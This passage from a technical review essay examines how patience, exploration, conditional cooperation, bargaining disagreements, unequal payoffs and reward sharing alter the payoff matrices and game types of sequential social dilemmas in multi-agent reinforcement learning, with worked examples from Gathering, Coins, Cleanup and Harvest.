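They present these plots as examples of what the method can do and don't discuss the results. The difference in patience is large for this game, because an empty spot with one or two apples nearby takes 100 steps on average to regrow an apple. An apple 100 steps away is worth 37 percent of an immediate one at a discount factor of 0.99, but less than 0.01 percent at 0.9. The impatient agents therefore have almost no reason to leave apples in a sparse patch, even when nobody else can take them.

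The appendix curves for network size come closer than Leibo and colleagues' experiment to measuring payoffs by capacity. They show what an agent earns with a large or small network when a given number of the others have large ones. But the agents are grouped by network size, not by whether they cooperate or defect. An agent with a large network might harvest more carefully or strip patches faster, so the curves can't show whether greater capacity makes restraint worthwhile.

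### When patience changes the payoffs directly

Patience can affect the outcome by changing what agents learn. If the payoffs are discounted returns, it can also change the dilemma type while the policies stay the same. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, using a model of collective action under the risk of environmental collapse.

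In the lecture notes *Dynamic Interactions*, Barfuss works through a two-player version. While the environment is prosperous, each player decides every year whether to contribute 5 to a public good. Contributions grow by a factor of 1.2, and the players share the result equally. In a single year without a collapse, the payoffs are R = 1, S = −2, T = 3 and P = 0, so greed and fear are both 2.

Defecting can also make the environment collapse, with a probability of 1 percent per year if one player defects and 2 percent if both do. After a collapse, both players get a fixed bad payoff every year, whatever they do, and the chance of recovery is 0.01 percent per year.

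Barfuss compares a policy that always contributes with one that never does. Neither reacts to what the other player has done. If each year after a collapse brings −5, his formulas give the following payoffs, expressed as discounted averages per year:

| Discount factor | R | S | T | P | Greed, T − R | Fear, P − S | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | −2.50 | 1.66 | −1.45 | 0.66 | 1.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
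| 0.98 | 1 | −3.00 | 0.32 | −2.52 | −0.68 | 0.48 | Stag hunt |
| 0.998 | 1 | −4.48 | −3.62 | −4.53 | −4.62 | −0.05 | No dilemma |

Greed disappears at a discount factor of about 0.970 and fear at about 0.995. Barfuss calls the three regions tragedy, coordination and comedy.

A rough calculation explains the first change. Against a cooperator, defecting for one year gains 2 but adds a 1 percent chance of a collapse, which would lower the reward by 6 a year, from 1 to −5. At a discount factor of 0.95, future years together count as about 20 years at full value, so the expected loss is 0.01 × 6 × 20 = 1.2, less than the gain. At 0.98, they count as about 50 years, so the expected loss is 3, more than the gain.

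Fear takes more patience to overcome because a player facing a defector can only halve the risk of collapse by contributing. The player also has less to protect, since it loses 2 a year when it contributes alone.

If a year after the collapse brought a payoff of −3 instead of −5, fear would remain at every discount factor, so patience could turn the game into a stag hunt but couldn't remove the dilemma. Barfuss and colleagues also found that with many players, the game changes type only if the collapse is severe in proportion to their number.

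Joosten (2011), in *Social Dilemmas, Time Preferences and Technology Adoption in a Commons Problem*, had reached a similar conclusion about fishing. Agents choose between a technique that lets the fish recover and one that catches more now but less later. Which social dilemma they face depends on how they discount future catches.

An experimenter who measures payoffs in a simulated world therefore has to separate the discount factor's effect on what agents learn from its possible use in adding up their rewards. If the experimenter calculates the matrices for patient and impatient agents from undiscounted totals, any difference in game type must come from the agents' policies or from chance. If each matrix uses the agents' own discount factor, the game type could differ even when the policies are identical.

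Patience also does not always affect behaviour as it did in Gathering. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a study in which learners played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a grid, and a higher discount factor enlarged the clusters of cooperators until everyone cooperated. The delayed reward in Gathering comes from removing a rival, while in games like Barfuss's it comes from keeping something valuable intact. Patience favours the choice with the better long-run consequences, which need not be cooperation.

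### Exploration with the payoffs held fixed

How much agents explore during training can determine whether they cooperate, even if it changes none of the payoffs for fixed policies. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies two learners in a world that is either prosperous or degraded. In the prosperous state, a player can give up 1 unit of payoff so that the other gains 5. The world stays prosperous if both do this and becomes degraded if either refuses. In the degraded state, both get nothing, and the world has a 5 percent chance of recovering at each step.

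A single step in the prosperous state is a prisoner's dilemma, with R = 4, S = −1, T = 5 and P = 0. Over the whole game, with a discount factor of 0.9, the choice between always cooperating and always defecting would instead have payoffs of R = 40, S = −1.4, T = 6.9 and P = 0. R now exceeds T, so greed is no longer a reason to defect, but P still exceeds S, so fear is. The game over these policies is therefore a stag hunt.

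Geng and colleagues gave agents a reward for keeping their choices varied and changed its strength, η. Agents ended up cooperating from only about half of the possible starting policies when η was 0.5, but from every starting policy that used both actions when η was 1.5. The same reward weakened cooperation when η was 3 or 5.5.

The effect follows from how preferences change during learning. Let z be the logarithm of the odds that an agent cooperates, and let D be how much more it expects to earn by cooperating now than by defecting now. Then

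dz/dt = D − ηz

The second term constantly pulls z towards zero, where both actions are equally likely, so an agent can keep a strong preference only if the preferred action keeps earning more. When the other player always defects, D is −1 and z settles at −1/η. The agent then cooperates about 12 percent of the time at η = 0.5 and about 34 percent at η = 1.5. If both agents cooperate that often, the world stays prosperous more often, which raises D and leads them to cooperate still more.

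This example also shows why the matrix may be a poor guide to what agents learn. According to the payoffs above, committing to cooperation is worthwhile if the other player has more than about a 4 percent chance of being a committed cooperator. But a player that chooses at random on every step will soon ruin the prosperous state. If both players choose this way, cooperating becomes worthwhile only when each cooperates on about 48 percent of the steps.

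The result doesn't contradict Weng and Lee's finding, described earlier, that exploration reduced cooperation on a grid. Their agents shared one network and played games whose payoffs didn't depend on the state of the world. Geng and colleagues caution that random individual actions may not help in games like Gathering, where an agent must take a coherent series of actions to try a different strategy.

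### Stronger learners and language models

Recent studies have measured payoff curves with newer learners but haven't isolated the effect of capacity. In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues trained agents with newer methods than the Q-learning used in 2017. They also used different maps and rules, so comparing their curves with the older ones can't show what the learning method contributed.

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues measured curves with GPT-6-Luna in all five positions. A more capable model might well produce different curves. In OpenCleanup, a lone cooperator must learn to clean before it can earn anything, so a model that learned this sooner would raise C(0), the payoff for cooperating among defectors. But a better defector might also learn to clean when nobody else does, which would raise D(0), the payoff when everyone defects. Fear could then appear in a game where the measured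 curves showed only greed. Nobody can tell in advance which payoff would rise more.

Most other work on language models in social dilemmas uses games with known payoffs, so it measures only behaviour. Its results don't support a simple rule that more capable models cooperate more, or less:

- In public goods games, reasoning models cooperated less than other language models, according to *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025). The same paper describes an earlier study of a shared resource in which smaller models often took too much.
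- *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that the company behind a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation.
- *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see. In a prisoner's dilemma without explicit reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time when it saw one round, 59 percent with ten and 25 percent with eighty. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-12B cooperated practically always, however many rounds they saw.

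Memory can affect cooperation in opposite ways, depending on how an agent uses it. This may explain why GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation declined, while Leibo and colleagues found that a larger store of experience reduced defection. Their agents used the store as training data and saw only the current observation when choosing an action. A language model reads the history while it decides, so it can react to a particular defection.

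## What a label based on two policies leaves out

A policy that reacts to its partner's behaviour doesn't fit well as either a cooperator or a defector, because it acts like one with some partners and like the other with others. Its payoff therefore can't be predicted from a table of unconditional cooperators and defectors. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies its partner's last move.

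### Adding a conditional cooperator

Suppose two players play ten rounds of the textbook prisoner's dilemma, with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1 in each round. Each picks one policy for the whole episode. A player's total is then:

| Own policy | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Always defect | 40 | 10 | 13 |
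| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

Without tit-for-tat, this is a prisoner's dilemma with greed and fear both equal to 10, and its only equilibrium is mutual defection. When tit-for-tat is included, it is also an equilibrium for both players to use it, because each earns 30 and can't get more by switching to either of the other policies. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since a player who switched to tit-for-tat would earn 9 instead of 10.

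An experimenter who used tit-for-tat as the cooperating policy would measure R = 30, S = 9, T = 13 and P = 10. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt, and tit-for-tat does better than defecting if the partner has more than about a 6 percent chance of also playing tit-for-tat.

The cooperative equilibrium is not entirely secure, though. Wellman and colleagues call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers with any other strategy would do worse in a population that plays it. Among the three policies, always defecting is stable in this sense, but tit-for-tat is not, because an unconditional cooperator earns the same 30 and can spread. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than 63 percent of a tit-for-tat population, defecting again earns more.

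In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) built a similar policy for Markov games. They first trained a cooperating policy on the sum of both players' rewards and a defecting policy on each player's own reward. The conditional policy starts by cooperating. At each step, it simulates how much more the partner gains from its actual move than from the cooperative one, and adds this to a running total. When the total passes a threshold, the policy defects until the partner loses more than it gained, and then cooperates again.

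They tested it in Coins, a two-player coin-collecting game, with 1,000 matches for each pair of policies. Their results imply the payoffs below. The value of T in the second row assumes that an unconditional cooperator earns between 63 and 68 against the conditional policy.

| Policy used as the cooperator | R | S | T | P | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 68 | −56 | 109 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
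| Conditional | 63 | −14 | 30 to 35 | 2 | Stag hunt |

The type therefore changes here, as it did in the invented example, while the rules and the defectors stay the same. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried a stricter policy that defects forever after any departure from the expected action. It treated harmless differences as defection and scored 2 against itself, the same as two defectors.

A conditional policy needs some record of the past. Leibo and colleagues' agents chose actions from the current observation alone, so a cooperator in Gathering couldn't retaliate for an earlier hit. The matrix therefore compares policies without memory, and agents with memory could have other equilibria in the same environment.

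Conditional cooperation is harder to target in a group. In Cleanup, for example, an agent that stops cleaning the river punishes the other cleaners along with the defectors. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) nevertheless extended the idea to Harvest and Cleanup, with agents that learn to reciprocate by imitation. The latest payoff curves, from Guo and colleagues' *OpenSocialJax*, compare only two roles. A third prompt, with instructions to cooperate only while enough others do, would be easy to add.

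### Training a new agent against the labelled ones

Nobody can list every policy that might matter, but an experimenter can extend the test suggested earlier for Cleanup to search for one that does better than both labelled policies:

1. Fill all seats but one with labelled policies, x of them cooperators, and switch off their learning.
2. Train a new agent in the empty seat on its own reward, several times and from different starting policies.
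3. Compare its return with C(x) and D(x).
4. If it beats both, add it to the set of policies and repeat the measurements.

A player's regret is the most it could gain by switching strategies. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021) points out that calculating regret in the full game requires finding a best response, and that reinforcement learning is often the best method available for this. As analysts add strategies to the tested set, the lowest regret achievable with that set never rises. It reaches zero exactly when the set contains an equilibrium of the full game.

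However, the table grows quickly with the number of policies. Five players can form six kinds of group with two policies, 21 with three and 56 with four.

The search can also miss conditional cooperation. In the ten-round game, defecting is the best reply both to a partner who always cooperates and to one who always defects. A new agent trained only against those two would learn to defect, which would seem to confirm the original result. To avoid this, the experimenter has to include a conditional cooperator among the co-players before training.

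Lerer and Peysakhovich trained new selfish agents against fixed partners in Coins. The agents learned to take every coin when the partner always cooperated or always defected. They learned to cooperate when the partner used the conditional policy, and both players earned more.

The same test would reveal a flaw in tit-for-tat in the ten-round game. Against it, a new agent that can count rounds would cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, for a total of 31. Two such agents would earn 28 each, and either could get 29 by defecting one round earlier. Lerer and Peysakhovich's training games could end at any step, which removes this incentive.

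The skill of the co-players an agent trains with also matters. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) trained best-response agents against populations whose members valued others' rewards to different degrees. In its prisoner's dilemma environment, the best-response agents defected against every test partner, as expected for that type of game. In Externality Mushrooms, agents that had trained with both less skilled and fully trained co-players did better than agents that had trained only with fully trained ones. Early versions of the labelled policies are therefore useful training partners too.

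Finally, a partner that is still learning differs from any fixed policy. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) studied agents that take account of how their partners learn. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, these agents started with about a 1 percent chance of cooperating and trained in a group that included ordinary learners. They escaped mutual defection and learned to cooperate fully with each other. An equilibrium in the payoff table rules out gains from switching between the listed policies, but not gains from changing what the partner learns.

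### When cooperators want different outcomes

Two agents can both be willing to cooperate and still fail because they expect different forms of cooperation. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call a game a bargaining problem if it has several efficient equilibria and the players disagree about which is best. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one player better off without hurting the other.

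In their simplest example, two people choose a concert. If both choose Bach, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose different concerts, neither gets anything. Three reasonable principles lead to different choices. Bach gives the higher total, Stravinsky gives the more equal result, and tossing a coin to decide which concert both attend gives the highest product of their average payoffs.

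Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, measured what such disagreement costs when the game repeats for 100 steps. They adapted Lerer and Peysakhovich's conditional policy to aim either for the highest total or for a more equal outcome, with 40 training runs:

| Pairing | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both aim for the total, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
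| Both aim for equality, trained together | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both aim for the total, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| One aims for each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Agents that follow no stated principle can also do worse with partners from a different run. In one method, each learner anticipates its effect on the other's learning. Partners from the same run averaged 2.69 and 1.34, while partners from different runs averaged about half as much, 1.30 and 0.70.

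The concert game isn't a social dilemma, because nobody gains by going to a different concert. Stastny and colleagues therefore built a version of Coins that is both a dilemma and a bargaining problem. Players can pick up some coins only together, and always doing this gives the highest total but favours one player. A fair player would occasionally let the other take an individual coin. The conditional policy sometimes treated this compensation as defection and punished it.

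This affects the payoff matrix through R, the payoff for mutual cooperation. Suppose cooperators have two equally common conventions. A pair with the same convention earns 10 each, while a pair with different conventions earns 2 each. Against defectors, the convention makes no difference:

| Pairs of cooperators | R | S | T | P | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained together | 10 | 3 | 8 | 5 | Stag hunt |
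| Drawn at random from many runs | 6 | 3 | 8 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The greed in the second row comes entirely from failed coordination. Willis and colleagues used cooperators that had trained together in a single run. Leibo and colleagues drew theirs from a pool of policies, so many pairs had probably not trained together.

Stastny and colleagues argue that Gathering, Wolfpack and the ordinary Coins game don't pose a bargaining problem, since each has a cooperative outcome that treats the players alike. Cooperative policies can still be incompatible. In Wolfpack, if one wolf waits beside the prey while the other first looks for its partner, the pair may waste time even though both are cooperating. Experimenters can check for this by measuring R twice, once for partners trained together and once for partners trained apart.

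A large difference would suggest that the agents need a way to agree rather than stronger reasons to cooperate. Stastny and colleagues propose a policy under which a player accepts several principles. If its partner seems to follow a different acceptable principle, the player picks again among its own, and it punishes only behaviour that none of them would justify. With this policy, coordination failed only when the two players had no principle in common. However, a flexible player ends up with whatever outcome a stubborn partner prefers.

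### Players with unequal payoffs

A single matrix also assumes that the players are interchangeable. *Fairness over Equality* drops this assumption by using two kinds of agent in two versions of Coins and two of Harvest. In one version of Coins, one player gains 1.5 points per coin and loses 3 when the other takes its coin, while the other player gains 0.5 and loses 1. In the second version, after one particular player takes the other's coin, only that player's own coins appear for the next 25 steps. Both Harvest versions have ten agents. In one, apples have a different value for half of the agents, and in the other, half have a different width of the beam that removes others.

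The study plots separate payoff curves for each kind of agent, using five experiments of ten episodes each. Cooperators can't take the other player's coins in Coins, and in Harvest they can't use the beam or pick apples in sparse areas. In all four versions, both kinds of agent earned more by defecting. When the two kinds differed in how coins appear, the advantage shifted from one player to the other as cooperation increased.

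The rules suggest why unequal coin values don't produce different types. Using the same simple assumptions as for Coingame earlier, the payoffs per coin are:

| Player | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High reward | 0.75 | −0.375 | 1.125 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Low reward | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The high-reward player's payoffs are all three times the other player's. Both face a prisoner's dilemma, and for both, greed and fear are each half the gain from mutual cooperation. Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number never changes the type of game that player faces.

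Two players face different dilemmas when the inequality changes the order of their payoffs. For example, let player 1 have the payoffs of chicken from the first section and player 2 those of the stag hunt:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |

Player 1 has greed but no fear, and player 2 has fear but no greed. If both cooperate, player 1 gains by defecting. Player 2 then gains by defecting too, after which player 1 does better by cooperating again, and then so does player 2. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so in the only equilibrium the players randomise. Each cooperates half the time and gets 2 on average, although mutual cooperation would give them 3 and 4.

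Averaging the two players' payoffs hides all of this. The averages are R = T = 3.5 and S = P = 0.5, so the gaps T − R and P − S are both zero and there seems to be no dilemma. The conditions in *Fairness over Equality* also exclude the game, because the two players have no motive in common. The definition by Willis and colleagues includes the game, because it only requires that each agent gain by defecting in at least one situation. For unequal players, it is therefore better to report a type for each player and look for equilibria in the full table.

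Larger groups need more than two separate curves. In Harvest with five agents of each kind, if three of an agent's co-players cooperate, it may matter whether they have wide or narrow beams. An agent has four co-players of its own kind and five of the other, which makes 30 possible combinations of cooperators but only ten possible totals. A plot against the total number of cooperators averages over the combinations that share a total.

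### One matrix for different games

Leibo and colleagues point out that many Markov games can have the same payoff matrix. Someone who modelled Gathering and Wolfpack using only their prisoner's dilemma matrices would predict the same behaviour in both. Yet giving the agents larger neural networks increased defection in Gathering and reduced it in Wolfpack. The researchers conclude that the matrix leaves out how hard each policy is to learn.

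Their point isn't that a more realistic model is always better. If the two kinds of model led to the same conclusions, they would prefer the simpler one. They list several things about learning that the payoffs don't capture:

- It may be hard to learn to cooperate with a partner that keeps defecting, or to defect well against a cooperator.
- Either choice may require coordination. In a narrow corridor, cooperating might mean stepping aside for a partner, and defecting might mean blocking a rival.
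- One of the two policies may simply be more complex, as attacking is in Gathering and joint hunting is in Wolfpack.

The argument is a convincing case against using one matrix to predict how every kind of learner behaves. It is weaker evidence that the matrix would miss the effect of network size, because without separate matrices for small and large networks, we can't tell whether the payoffs also changed with size.

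If the payoffs did stay the same, the type would still predict what a skilled player gains by switching from one labelled policy to the other, but not which policy a beginner learns first or how long that takes. Agents in two games of the same type may therefore need different training. In a Wolfpack-like game, they may need practice at hunting together, while similar practice with the beam in Gathering would probably make things worse.

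The payoff table doesn't show how long beginners take to learn against each labelled policy. An experimenter could measure this by training beginners against each one and recording how long they take to match the return of an experienced cooperator or defector. In Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich found that beginners learned much more slowly against a trained defector, which grabbed the coins before they could.

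A single environment name can also cover many games. Guo and colleagues draw the hidden rules of OpenCleanup from about 58 million possibilities and those of OpenHarvest from about 60 million. In OpenHarvest, an apple's ripeness independently affects its reward and how fast it grows back. Under some rules, the most rewarding apples grow back fastest, so an agent that waits for them also helps the group, while under others they grow back slowest. The published curves average over three sets of rules, so they can't show whether the dilemma is the same in each. Separate curves for the most and least favorable rules would be a useful check.

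### The self-interest level

The type doesn't show how strong a dilemma is. Willis and colleagues measure this by how much of its own reward an agent can keep while cooperation still pays. With the reward sharing described earlier, where each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward, the self-interest level is

s* = max{s : R′ᵢ(C, others) > R′ᵢ(D, others) for every agent i}

where R′ᵢ is agent i's reward after sharing, and C and D are its cooperating and defecting policies. The level lies between 1/n and 1. At 1/n, each agent prefers whatever raises the total. By their definition of a dilemma, cooperation always does.

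If the payoffs are known, the level follows from two quantities. Let L be what an agent loses by cooperating and E what all the others gain from it together. Cooperating pays when

s < E / (E + (n − 1)L)

In the five-player chicken game from the section on payoff curves, whenever at least one co-player cooperates, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 3 and raises the others' total payoff by 16. The limit is 16/28, or about 57 percent. When nobody else cooperates, cooperating raises the agent's own payoff even without sharing.

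For Markov games, Willis and colleagues estimate the level from learning instead:

1. Train selfish agents, adding players one at a time up to the full group.
2. Lower s in steps and continue training at each step. With seven players, the steps run from valuing one's own apple 20 times as much as another agent's to valuing both equally.
3. Find the s with the highest average total reward over five training runs.
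4. Choose the largest s whose total is not significantly lower, using Dunnett's test, which compares several averages with one reference.

They start from selfish agents because these should be the hardest to convert. If even they learn to cooperate, cooperation is probably the only stable outcome at that level of sharing. The average totals near the threshold were:

| Share kept, s | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
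|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | **540** | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | **4,613** |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

The estimate is 0.29 to 0.33 for Commons Harvest and 0.25 to 0.29 for Clean Up. Both are far below 1, so agents have to share most of their rewards before they reliably cooperate.

The difference between the two games is much less certain. In Clean Up, the total at 0.29 was lower than the best total with a p-value of 0.06, and Willis and colleagues rejected 0.29 because they had set their threshold at 0.1. With the more common threshold of 0.05, they would have accepted it, and both games would have had the same estimate. They also caution that longer training or more runs could change the results slightly.

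Cooperation can also occur above the level s*. The researchers trained agents that knew the game but had never met other players. These agents learned to cooperate at s* and, more slowly, at a slightly higher s. They did not learn to cooperate when they kept all their rewards. The outcome above s* may therefore depend on where the agents start.

The measure adds a common scale and a practical target. Agents could agree in advance to share a fixed part of their rewards, and Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could do the same with their profits. But the level doesn't show whether greed or fear is the obstacle. Lowering the return of a lone cooperator from 2 to 0 turned the five-player chicken game into a prisoner's dilemma but left its self-interest level at 57 percent, because the limit comes from groups with more cooperators.

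The level also doesn't apply to every stag hunt. In the grid version with the design payoffs, a player who hunts alone loses 3 and brings the partner nothing. Even equal sharing can't make hunting alone worthwhile. Willis and colleagues' definition excludes such a game because the first player to cooperate lowers the total payoff. Players in such a game need confidence that both will hunt.

An estimate based on learning also depends on both the agents' incentives and their skill. If agents fail to learn how to clean the river together, the estimated level may be too low even though cooperating would be in their interest. One way to check is to calculate s* with the formula above from Willis and colleagues' payoff curves, which give an agent's loss from cooperating and the effect on the group's total for every mix of seven players. If that value were well above 0.29 in Clean Up, the agents'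 difficulty in learning to cooperate would explain part of the low estimate.
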